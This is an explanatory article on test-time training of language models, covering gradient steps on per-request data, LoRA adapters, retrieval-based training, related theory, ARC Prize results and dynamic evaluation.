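# Test-time training of language models, and the access to weights and gradients it requires

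## What it means to train a model while it is being used

Test-time training is a family of machine-learning methods that change a model's weights, the numbers inside it that training sets, while the model is in use. For each request, the system takes a few training steps on data it draws from the request, answers with the changed weights, and usually discards the change afterwards. Ordinarily, a developer trains a language model, freezes its weights and deploys it, so every user gets answers from the same weights. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the train-then-infer paradigm (inference means running a trained model) in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, and survey the many ways researchers now depart from it.

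A training step requires the model's weights and a backward pass through the model to compute gradients, so access to its answers alone is not enough. Users who have downloaded the model can run the step themselves, but users who reach it over a network depend on the provider to run it.

### Loss, gradient and a single step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. This computation is called the forward pass. The weights are the numbers the model uses to perform it, and a large model has billions of them.

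The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Papers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens. The text needs no labeling, since each token in a document is the correct answer for the position before it.

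The gradient gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight were slightly higher. The backward pass obtains all these numbers in one sweep, working from the loss back through the network's layers with the help of intermediate results from the forward pass. Then comes the step itself:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the person running the training chooses. Take a toy model with a two-token vocabulary and one weight w, which gives the first token a probability of 1/(1 + e^−w). At w = 0 that probability is 0.5. Suppose the first token comes next. The loss is 0.69 and the gradient is −0.5. A step with a learning rate of 1 moves w to 0.5, which raises the probability to 0.62 and lowers the loss to 0.47. Real learning rates are much smaller. *Mind the Gap* (2021), which updated a language model on a stream of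 documents, used values between 0.00005 and 0.001.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how such a step can serve as memory. The example uses a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with its attention layers removed. Those layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so without them the model predicts each token only from the one just before it, and has no information about the first token when it predicts the third. But if the system first takes a gradient step on predicting the second token from the first, the new weights hold some information about the first token, and the model uses those weights to predict the third.

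### The procedure in four steps

Most versions of test-time training follow the same routine:

1. Build a small temporary dataset from the input.
2. Take a few gradient steps on that dataset, starting from the deployed weights.
3. Answer the request with the changed weights.
4. Restore the original weights before the next request.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, put the first three steps into a formula. With θ₀ for the deployed weights, D for the temporary dataset and L for the loss, the temporary weights are

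θ_D = argmin over θ of Σ L(d; θ), summed over every item d in D, with the search starting at θ₀

"Argmin" means the weights that make the sum as small as possible. In practice the system stops after a few steps, usually well short of the minimum, so the starting point matters as much as the dataset. The fourth step is the reset. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) describes one method, SLOT, that runs the full cycle for each prompt under an "adapt-and-reset" protocol.

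Most of the difficulty is in the first step. The system does not have the right answer to the request, so it has to train on something related. The temporary dataset can contain worked examples supplied by the user, the text of the prompt, or material the model generates. For example, the system in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) identifies queries the model is uncertain about, generates training samples for each, and trains on those samples.

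Why should a lower loss on a substitute task lower the loss on the real one? Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, worked out an answer for image classifiers. Their network had to name the object in an unlabelled picture. They rotated the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle, which they knew. After one small step on the substitute task, the loss on the real task is approximately

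real loss before the step − learning rate × (gradient of real loss · gradient of substitute loss)

The term in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients, and it is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues proved that the real loss falls in this case if the losses are smooth and convex and the learning rate is small enough. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so they also measured the relationship. Across 75 sets of artificially corrupted images, the inner product and the improvement had a correlation of 0.93, which is strong evidence for one substitute task on one kind of network. The substitute task is closer to the real one when a language model trains on the document it is given, because predicting the next token of that text has the same form as predicting the tokens that follow it.

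### LoRA adapters

Training all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because it requires storing a gradient for every weight. The popular Adam optimiser also keeps two running averages per weight. Many methods therefore keep the original weights fixed and train a small addition to them. The usual choice is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

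A weight matrix W₀ turns an input vector x into W₀x. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the output becomes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is 4096 by 4096 and the adapter has rank 16, then B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters as the rank times the sum of the two dimensions, which here is 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072. The full matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, 128 times as many.

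The drawback is that an adapter of rank 16 can shift the layer's output along at most 16 directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting to a task needs few directions, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide.

LoRA is convenient for temporary changes. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until the first training step. The change is also a separate term, so it can be undone by dropping the adapter, or by subtracting BA if it has been merged into the matrix. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3, LoRA reduced memory use from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Speed improved less, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor. The forward and backward passes still have to run through the frozen network, so someone who holds only the 131,072 adapter numbers cannot compute their gradient. It depends on the 16.8 million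 frozen weights in the matrix and on the layers above.

### Three ways to adapt a model

Test-time training sits between two more familiar practices, fine-tuning and prompt-only adaptation. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a prepared dataset before deployment. Prompt-only adaptation changes the text the model receives and leaves its weights unchanged. When that text contains examples of a task and the model's answers follow their pattern, this is called in-context learning.

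| | Fine-tuning | Test-time training | Prompt-only adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | All weights, or an adapter | All weights, a chosen subset, or an adapter | The input text; no weights |
| On what data | A dataset that someone prepared in advance | A small dataset drawn from the current input | Instructions, examples, retrieved passages or stored notes |
| When | Before deployment | During use, before or between parts of the answer | During use |
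| How long the change lasts | Across many requests, until the developer replaces the model | One request or one session, in the standard form | As long as the text stays in the prompt |
| What access it needs | Weights and gradients, or a provider that runs the training | Weights and gradients at the moment of the request, or a provider that takes the step | Input and output only |

Spending more computation on an answer, through longer reasoning or many sampled attempts, does not change the weights. Niu and colleagues classify this as test-time scaling, as opposed to test-time learning. Their classification differs slightly from the table's because they count prompts and external memory as part of a model's state. Under their scheme, a system that rewrites its own prompt is learning at test time, even though it needs no access to weights.

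How long a change lasts does not reliably show whether the model's weights were updated. *Sensi* (2026) describes a game-playing agent with frozen weights that writes its findings to a database. The system inserts notes from this database into the prompt at every turn, which carries knowledge across hundreds of turns, far longer than most weight updates last. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gives a similar ordering: revised outputs vanish with the episode, test-time weight updates last for a session, and changes to the surrounding prompts, tools and memory can accumulate indefinitely.

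Some writers doubt that the approach in the middle column is of much use for language models. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) discuss the closely related test-time adaptation. They judge that temporary updates by backward pass take too much compute to be practical at the scale of large language models, and that prompting does an equivalent job there. The claim about compute is too strong. Akyürek and colleagues trained adapters for individual tasks on a model with 8 billion parameters, and *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports gradient adaptation on open models of up to 27 billion. Whether prompting does an equivalent job has to be tested by experiment, and the answer varies with the task.

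### Where the borders blur

People drop the reset more often than any other part of the procedure. Sun and colleagues already had an online version for images that arrive in a stream. It takes one gradient step per image instead of the standard version's ten, and it starts each update from the weights left by the previous image. This assumes that neighbouring images come from similar conditions. In *Mind the Gap*, updates likewise accumulate from document to document, over a test set that spans two years. After enough documents, the result looks a good deal like a model fine-tuned on recent text.

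There is a halfway house. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, add a term to the step that pulls the weights back towards their original values:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient + decay rate × (original weights − old weights)

Each update then fades exponentially as later ones arrive, and nobody has to decide when to reset.

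One update can also serve many requests. Akyürek and colleagues normally train a separate adapter for each task, but they also tried training a single adapter on examples pooled from many tasks, which helped on one of their two benchmarks and hurt on the other. Test-time reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards from the model's own attempts, typically updates the model on the whole test set before answering. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that real requests come in one at a time.

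*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines test-time training as training that poses a potentially different learning problem for each test instance. This excludes a chatbot that its developer fine-tunes every hour on the latest news, because everyone uses the same model at any given moment. Niu and colleagues add that the training must benefit the system currently in use, so collecting signals from today's requests to train next month's model does not count. The online image classifier meets both criteria, and the pooled adapter is a borderline case.

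### Where the idea came from

Training a model while it is being used is an older idea than large neural networks. In *Local Learning Algorithms*, Bottou and Vapnik (1992) proposed waiting for a test input, finding the training examples nearest to it, and training on those before making a prediction. Atkeson (1997) explained the reason in a survey. Once the query is known, a system can fit a model to the region around it and need not fit all the data at once. Bottou recalls in *Locally Regularized Learning Systems* that the method reached a 3.3% error rate on a character-recognition benchmark, a record that stood for three months, but that the algorithm was "quite slow".

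Transductive learning started from a related principle. Vladimir Vapnik's advice was to "get the answer that you really need, but not a more general one" (quoted in Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*). *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines* (Joachims, 1999) applied this principle to sorting documents. A support vector machine draws a boundary between classes, and the transductive kind places that boundary using both the labelled documents and the unlabelled ones it has to sort. It usually needs a batch of test documents to be of much use, while most later methods can work from a single input.

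Language modelling researchers developed the idea separately and called it dynamic evaluation. Krause and colleagues credit it to Mikolov and colleagues, who in 2010 took a gradient step after every token of the test text. Krause and colleagues instead divide the text into short segments. They score each segment with the current weights before taking one gradient step on it, so that no segment influences its own score. Processing several texts in parallel requires storing separate weights for each, a memory problem that LoRA later addressed. To reduce the memory needed, they adapted only an extra matrix that starts at zero and acts on some of the network's internal units. In one model with 46 million parameters, this left 250,000 numbers to adapt.

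The name "test-time training" comes from a 2020 machine-learning conference paper by Sun and colleagues, in which a network learned to predict how pictures had been rotated. Their method cut the error on CIFAR-10.1, a freshly collected version of a standard photo test, from 16.7% to 15.9%, compared with a network that had the same training but kept its weights fixed. The method brought no improvement on video frames of aeroplanes. Many of those frames had black margins on two sides, which gave the rotation away, and an aeroplane against open sky often has no obvious right way up. The network therefore learned nothing about aeroplanes from predicting the rotation, because the task was either trivial or impossible.

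### Two uses of one name

Since 2024 "test-time training" has had a second meaning, and the two are easy to confuse. Everything so far concerns explicit gradient steps on a model that already exists. The second meaning concerns a type of layer. Many sequence models carry a hidden state, a summary of fixed size that the network revises at each token. In the layers that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, the hidden state is itself a small model f with weights W, and the revision is a gradient step on a loss internal to the layer:

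W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇‖f(k_t; W_{t−1}) − v_t‖²

Here η is the learning rate, and k_t and v_t are two different projections of the current token, called its key and value. The step makes f better at producing the value from the key. The weights it changes are called the layer's fast weights. An earlier training phase, the outer loop, sets the projections and the rest of the network, while the inner loop changes W, starting over for each text.

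The simplest case shows how much this differs from ordinary training. Let f be a matrix, so that f(k) = Wk, start W at zero, compute every gradient at that starting point, and set η to ½. Each token then adds v_t k_tᵀ to W, and the layer is identical to linear attention, which is not usually described as training. The "training" here is part of the forward pass. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes a memory that changes as the model processes text from pretrained parameters that stay fixed. Akyürek and colleagues call the two uses related but distinct.

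The two senses differ greatly in the access they require. In the first, somebody has to add a training step to a finished model, using its weights and gradients. In the second, the update is part of the architecture, so anyone who runs the model also runs the update, and the customer of a hosted model would get it without asking. The expense comes earlier and falls on the developer. *Select-TTT* (2026) notes that such layers often require expensive pretraining from scratch, and that updating after every token is slow on hardware built for parallel work.

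Recent designs have brought the two senses closer together. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use matrices already present in ordinary language models as the fast weights. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, also adapt released models without adding fast-weight layers. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* sorts the field into three groups: gradient steps on existing models, memory layers whose update rule is part of pretraining, and whole models that developers train to make use of their own updates. The last group changes ordinary weights, as in the first sense, but relies on earlier training to make those changes useful, as in the second.

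## Training on a task's examples and on retrieved text

Worked examples of a task include correct answers, so a system can train on them before it attempts the real question. Akyürek and colleagues developed a detailed recipe for this and tested it mainly on visual puzzles that most language models of 2024 handled badly. When a request comes without worked examples, the system can search a large collection for similar texts and train on those instead. For both methods, the researchers ran the training themselves on open-weight models such as Llama and GPT-2, which anyone can download and change.

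### From three demonstrations to a training set

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 and later renamed ARC-AGI. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which some rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver has two attempts. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model cannot simply learn the rules in advance.

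Take an invented puzzle with grids of two rows and two columns. Digits stand for colours, and a slash separates the rows.

| Pair | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 1 / 0 0 |
| B | 0 2 / 0 2 | 2 0 / 2 0 |
| C | 3 0 / 4 0 | 0 3 / 0 4 |
| Test | 0 5 / 6 0 | ? |

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, so the answer is 5 0 / 0 6.

The obvious way to train on this puzzle is to use the three pairs separately: given A's input, predict A's output, and so on. But the model will later see the test grid together with all three demonstrations, and this kind of training gives it no practice at working out a rule from demonstrations. Akyürek and colleagues therefore hold out one pair at a time and turn the rest into a small puzzle of the same form as the real one. They call these leave-one-out tasks. Since the remaining pairs can appear in any order, three demonstrations yield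 six items:

1. Show B, then C. Predict A's output.
2. Show C, then B. Predict A's output.
3. Show A, then C. Predict B's output.
4. Show C, then A. Predict B's output.
5. Show A, then B. Predict C's output.
6. Show B, then A. Predict C's output.

Six items are not much to train on, so the system makes more by altering the grids. Turning every grid in an item clockwise by 90 degrees gives a new item. Pair A becomes 0 1 / 0 0 → 0 0 / 0 1, and the rule is now to mirror from top to bottom. The rule changes in the same way for every pair in the item, so the model can still infer it from the pairs shown. Three rotations, two flips and a reflection along the diagonal turn the six items into 42. The full list in the paper has 20 alterations, including enlarging a grid, shifting it by a few cells and attaching a mirrored copy to it. That makes 126 items, and shuffling the colours produces more. The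 researchers capped the number at 250 per puzzle, and none of the items contains the test grid.

### The loss, the adapter and the vote

The model receives item 1 as one sequence: B's input and output, C's input and output, then A's input and output. Training could count errors on A's output alone, on C's output as well (which the model can predict once it has seen B), or on every token, including the inputs. Counting the outputs but not the inputs worked best. On ARC, the researchers did not count errors on the first pair's output, because nobody can infer a rule before seeing an example of it.

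The system trains a new LoRA adapter for each puzzle, making two passes through the training items, and then answers with the adapter in place. Before this, Akyürek and colleagues had fine-tuned the model once on a large number of synthetic puzzles, some of them generated by programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote for the purpose. All the ARC results below depend on that earlier fine-tuning.

The system asks the model for its single most likely answer to several altered versions of the puzzle, undoes each alteration, and votes on the results. The common method of sampling several answers and taking the most frequent works poorly for grids, because random variation is more likely to spoil a cell than to lead to a different line of thought. In the example, the rotated test grid is 6 0 / 0 5. A model that has learned the top-to-bottom rule answers 0 5 / 6 0, and rotating that back gives 5 0 / 0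 6, which counts as a vote for the correct grid. The system first keeps up to three of the most frequent answers for each alteration, then holds a second vote among all the answers kept to choose the two it submits. On the 80 development puzzles, this scored close to an oracle that picks the right answer whenever it is among the candidates.

Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one Nvidia A100 processor, or seven minutes per puzzle.

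### How much it helped

Akyürek and colleagues report that training raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on the 80 development puzzles from 5% to 29%. These figures look like counts of puzzles rather than percentages, because an appendix refers to 29 tasks solved, and the losses reported for weaker versions of the method fit only if 29 is a count. If so, accuracy rose from about 6% to 36%. Elsewhere the paper gives the gain as 27.5 percentage points, or 22 puzzles, which fits neither reading exactly. The improvement is large on any of these readings.

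On the full public validation set of 400 puzzles, the score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The higher score includes the voting procedure, so some of the gain may come from voting and not from the new weights. The researchers then applied their method to a stronger base model, the neural half of a system called BARC, and reached 53.0%. BARC's own version of test-time training had brought the same model to 39.3%. The other half of BARC does program synthesis, writing a program that turns each input into its output. Combining the two halves gave 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%, though the paper's results table lists 62.8% for the same combination. The best human solver scored 97.8%.

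The combined system scored only 47.5% on ARC's semi-private set, which outsiders cannot see. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those puzzles differ more from the training data than the public ones do. They also acknowledge that they chose settings such as the learning rate on the 80 development puzzles from the public set, and that Llama's original training data may have included the public puzzles. Both problems would inflate the public score more than the semi-private one, so 47.5% is the safer estimate of how well the system could do on new puzzles.

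The comparison is cleaner on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 tasks, mostly in ordinary language, such as putting adjectives in the right order or tracking objects that people swap. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, without preparatory fine-tuning, grid alterations or voting. The model scored 40.9% with no examples and 50.5% with ten examples of each task in the prompt and its weights frozen. Test-time training on the same ten examples raised the score to 57.8%, averaged over five random choices of examples. The run took about 15 minutes on an A100, far less per answer than on ARC, because one adapter was used for up to 240 questions on the same task.

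Results varied widely between tasks. Nine of the 27 gained at least five points. The biggest gains were in Dyck Languages (closing brackets in the right order), Ruin Names (spotting a humorous change to a name), Movie Recommendation and Hyperbaton (adjective order), and some tasks improved by 20 to 50 points. Thirteen tasks changed by less than two points. Boolean Expressions, which asks whether a logical formula is true, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that training helps with unfamiliar tasks that have a regular structure but does little for tasks that need step-by-step calculation. They did not let the model write out its reasoning in any of these experiments, so the results do not show how training would compare with a frozen model that reasons before it answers.

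Removing one part of the method at a time gave these results, with the ARC figures read as counts:

| Version | ARC puzzles solved, of 80 | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29 | 57.8% |
| Loss on the held-out answer only | 26 | 54.4% |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 | Higher than 57.8% |
| Pairs trained separately, without the in-context format | 18 | 51.5% |
| No alterations of the grids | 13 | Does not apply |
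| No training, examples in the prompt | 5 | 50.5% |

Leaving out the alterations reduced the number of solved ARC puzzles by 55%, dropping the in-context format reduced it by 38%, and sharing an adapter reduced it by 24%. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on the pairs separately was barely better than putting them in the prompt. Most of the benefit there came from practice in the exact format used at test time, which suggests that the training improves how the model uses examples at least as much as it stores the task in the weights.

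The researchers plausibly attribute the shared adapter's opposite effects to differences between the two sets of tasks. ARC puzzles all look alike, so an adapter trained on many of them receives conflicting gradients. BIG-Bench Hard tasks are easy to tell apart because they begin with different instructions, and some of them require related skills.

### Training on similar texts from a database

Few requests come with worked examples. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) instead used text from the Pile, a public collection of 210 million sequences from sources such as web pages, program code, patents and emails. They converted each sequence into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for similar texts. For each test text, their system found the 50 sequences with the closest embeddings and took one gradient step on each,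 or several if the sequence was very long. It then measured the loss on the test text and restored the original weights.

Training on the nearest neighbour first worked significantly better than training on it last, although one might expect the model to retain best what it saw last. Hardt and Sun suggest that the first step is the largest, so it should go to the most relevant text. This order also lets the system stop early, and 20 neighbours were enough for most of the gain.

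They measured performance in bits per byte, a form of the loss averaged over the length of the text, for which lower is better. For a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, the figure fell from 1.07 to 0.85 over the whole Pile and from 1.95 to 0.51 on program code. GPT-2 had seen little code in its original training, so on code it was mostly learning something new. On ordinary web text, which it had seen, the improvement was smaller, from 0.96 to 0.88, and on one collection of books the loss rose slightly.

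Three alternatives did worse over the whole Pile. Putting the neighbours in the prompt gave 1.06, almost no improvement. Dynamic evaluation, which trains on the earlier part of the test text, gave 1.03 and began to overfit after seven steps. Mixing the model's predictions with word counts from the neighbours gave 0.99. Prompting was a weak baseline, however, because most of the 50 neighbours did not fit in GPT-2's context of about a thousand tokens, and the model had not been trained to use retrieved passages.

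The system searched for neighbours using the same text it then had to predict, so the choice of neighbours could leak information about the answer. To test for this, Hardt and Sun repeated the experiment with the smallest GPT-2, searching with the first half of each text and scoring the model on the second half. Training reduced the loss to 83% of its original value, compared with 82% in the first experiment, so leakage explains little of the gain.

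The method needs a lot of equipment. The index and texts took up 2.1 terabytes across 180 servers, and a search took 1.35 seconds. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025) repeated the experiment with 20 neighbours for *Reproducibility Report* and found that training usually takes longer than searching. They confirmed the main result, with the smallest GPT-2's loss on code falling to 51% of its original value. On an older graphics card, the same model needed 13 seconds per test item on Wikipedia and 12 minutes per item on books. They also tried a newer reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which improved on mathematics but took about 130 seconds per item on an A100.

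### Choosing texts that add something

The nearest neighbours of a prompt often repeat one another. Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* with a question about Michael Jordan's age and the number of his children. A nearest-neighbour search returns one sentence that gives his age and another that gives his date of birth. A better pair would be his age and the fact that he has five children. Their algorithm, SIFT, picks each new text so as to leave as little uncertainty as possible about the response. It estimates the uncertainty after a set of texts as

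uncertainty = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k

Here x is the prompt, and k(x, x) is its similarity to itself, which is 1 for embeddings of unit length. The vector k holds the similarity of each chosen text to the prompt, and λ is a small constant. The matrix K penalises repetition because it holds the similarities of the chosen texts to one another.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, one for age and one for children, and the prompt were at (0.8, 0.6). Both sentences about age are at (1, 0), so their similarity to the prompt is 0.8. The sentence about children is at (0, 1), so its similarity is 0.6. With λ at 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the first sentence about age reduces the uncertainty from 1 to 0.366. Adding the other sentence about age reduces it only to 0.363. Adding the sentence about children instead reduces it to 0.010, even though that sentence is less similar to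 the prompt.

In tests on the Pile with the smallest GPT-2, 50 training steps reduced the loss to 78.3% of its original value with nearest neighbours and to 73.5% with the examples SIFT chose. SIFT's advantage was largest on summaries of medical research grants, where it reduced the loss to 53.8%, compared with 84.9% for nearest neighbours. It had no advantage on legal opinions and mathematics exercises. Taking all 50 steps on the single nearest neighbour raised the loss to 133.3%, which shows that duplicates in a database can make test-time training harmful.

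The system can use the same estimate to determine when to stop training. The estimate's correlation with the model's actual error was modest, about 0.4, but enough for a rule that ends training once the expected gain no longer justifies another step. Under this rule, a greeting to a chatbot would require almost no training.

Hübotter and colleagues also found that training on the selected texts was at least as good as putting them in the prompt, and that Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, beat a previous record on the Pile set by a model 30 times larger. These results date from 2023 and 2024 and come from small models that could read much less text at once than current ones. They also measure how well a model predicts text, which, as Hardt and Sun noted, leaves open whether it would complete more tasks.

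### Why a brief specialisation can help

GPT-Neo, the largest model in Hardt and Sun's experiments, improved with test-time training even though it had already trained on the entire Pile. This improvement is harder to explain than why training on code helps a model that has seen little code.

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Specialization after Generalization* that this training helps because even large models are too small for everything they have to represent. A model handles far more concepts than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and no single set of weights lets the model interpret all of them correctly for every input. But any one input involves only a few concepts. Brief training on similar data adjusts the weights so that the model handles those few better and the others worse.

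Retraining a model for one input can make it much worse at others, which is a good reason to restore the original weights after each request. In an experiment with handwritten digits, researchers took a trained image classifier and, for every test image, retrained its last layer on similar training images. Accuracy rose from 98.57% to 99.01%. But when they applied each of ten retrained layers to the whole test set, average accuracy was only 36.38%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gain was similar (78.33% to 79.39%), but the retrained layers were only slightly worse at other images.

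They also checked whether neighbouring images share a small number of concepts. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into separate features, and found that a group of 50 similar photographs activated about 180 features in total. A classifier restricted to about 40 of those features did just as well.

The mathematics compares two errors. Let d₁ be the number of concepts, d₂ the smaller number of dimensions in the model, s the number of concepts active in one input, k the number of neighbours and σ² the noise in their labels. Under the paper's assumptions, the squared error after local training is at most of the order of

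σ² · s · log(d₁/s) / k

The error bound for local training depends on the total number of concepts only through its logarithm, so a modest number of neighbours can be enough even when there are very many concepts. In an example constructed for a single model that has to serve every input, the error is 1 − d₂/d₁, where d₂ is the number of dimensions and d₁ the number of concepts. With 512 dimensions and 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The example is artificial, and the bound assumes that neighbours share few concepts and that training finds a solution using only those concepts.

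The theory predicts that larger models should gain less, because they have more capacity to represent concepts. Hübotter and colleagues observed this in the Qwen2.5 family of language models, where the benefit of training on neighbours shrank as the models grew. The largest model they could train on their hardware had 7 billion parameters, so any estimate of the benefit for today's biggest models is an extrapolation.

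A second body of theory fits the ARC experiments better, since there the training data are the user's own examples and the task is new. In *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) analysed a much simplified Transformer with one layer, which has to infer a linear rule with d unknown coefficients from n examples in its prompt. If the rule has unit size and the data have no noise, the frozen model's error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). One gradient step on k further examples of the same rule reduces the error by about

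k/(k + d) · d³/(n + d)³

With as many prompt examples as coefficients, the frozen model's error is about 0.5, and the step can reduce it by at most 0.125, or a quarter. With three times as many prompt examples, the error starts at 0.25 and the step can reduce it by at most 0.016, or about a sixteenth. In this model, a weight update therefore helps most when the prompt leaves the task badly underdetermined. The researchers also found that with enough examples of an unfamiliar task, training from blank weights can work better than training from the pretrained ones. In an experiment with TabPFN, a pretrained model for classifying data in tables, test-time training cut the number of examples the model needed by a factor of three to five.

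*A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) gives a related, probabilistic account. Pretraining gives a model a prior over the tasks it may be given, and in-context learning applies that prior to every prompt in a fixed way. If the prior is wrong for a task, more gradient steps, or steps in better-chosen directions, can correct it. This fits the results on BIG-Bench Hard, where the model probably knew the Boolean Expressions task from pretraining and already did well on it, so test-time training could improve its performance only a little and could also make it worse.

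### ARC after 2024

Per-task training became the standard method in the ARC Prize, an annual contest whose entrants run their systems offline on limited hardware. Entrants must therefore use a model whose weights they hold, which allows them to train it on each puzzle. The approach raised scores on the original puzzles from roughly 20–30% to over 40% in 2024, according to McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). In their report on that year's contest, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers predicted that test-time training would be the main way for systems based on language models to improve at tasks outside their pretraining.

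The 2025 contest used a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) again credit test-time training for the top score. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle by extending a 2024 system that trained on each puzzle and adding synthetic training data, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts at 103,000 puzzles. The third-place team, MindsAI, also trained on each puzzle and scored 12.64%. CompressARC, a system from a prize-winning paper, has no pretraining. It starts from a randomly initialized network with 76,000 parameters and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the original evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

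Systems that don't update the model's weights already scored higher than those that do when cost was not limited. Chollet and colleagues verified a program by the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. The program raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. They also warn that such scores partly reflect familiarity with ARC. Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention colours or ARC, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

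The 2026 results came out on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and four teams passed 85%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. At least one highly ranked system used methods quite unlike those of 2024. In that system, which Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, several copies of an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters write programs for each puzzle, test them and revise the results. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

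The contest also has a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on it without training any weights on the test games. The system keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out, and consults them later. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September in the organisers' standard setup, which lets a model carry notes forward. The same model scored 99.9% when run with OpenAI's own software, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100%, also in a setup its provider had adapted.

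## Gradient steps on the text a model is reading

When a request comes with a long document, the document can serve as training data, so no worked examples or database are needed. Dynamic evaluation trains the model on the document as the model reads it. For each chunk of text, the system records the loss, takes one gradient step to reduce it, and processes the next chunk with the updated weights. At the end of the document, it restores the original weights.

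The system has to record the loss on each chunk before it takes a gradient step on that chunk. Otherwise, with enough steps, it could report a loss near zero on any text, including random letters. With this order, each prediction depends only on earlier text. Multiplying the probabilities of all the chunks then gives a valid probability for the whole document, so the comparison with a frozen model is fair.

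### Early results

Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models*, applied the method to Transformer-XL, a model with 257 million parameters that carries stored results over from one segment of text to the next. In their tests on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the updates lowered perplexity by 9%, from 18.1 with the frozen model to 16.4. Transformer-XL's developers had reported 18.3 for the frozen model. Plain gradient steps lowered perplexity to 17.0, and an optimiser that scales each weight's step using statistics from the original training data lowered it further to 16.4.

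Stronger models improved less. On enwik8, a test of predicting raw Wikipedia text character by character, an older recurrent network improved from 1.24 to 1.08 bits per character. Transformer-XL improved a third as much as the older network, from 0.993 to 0.940.

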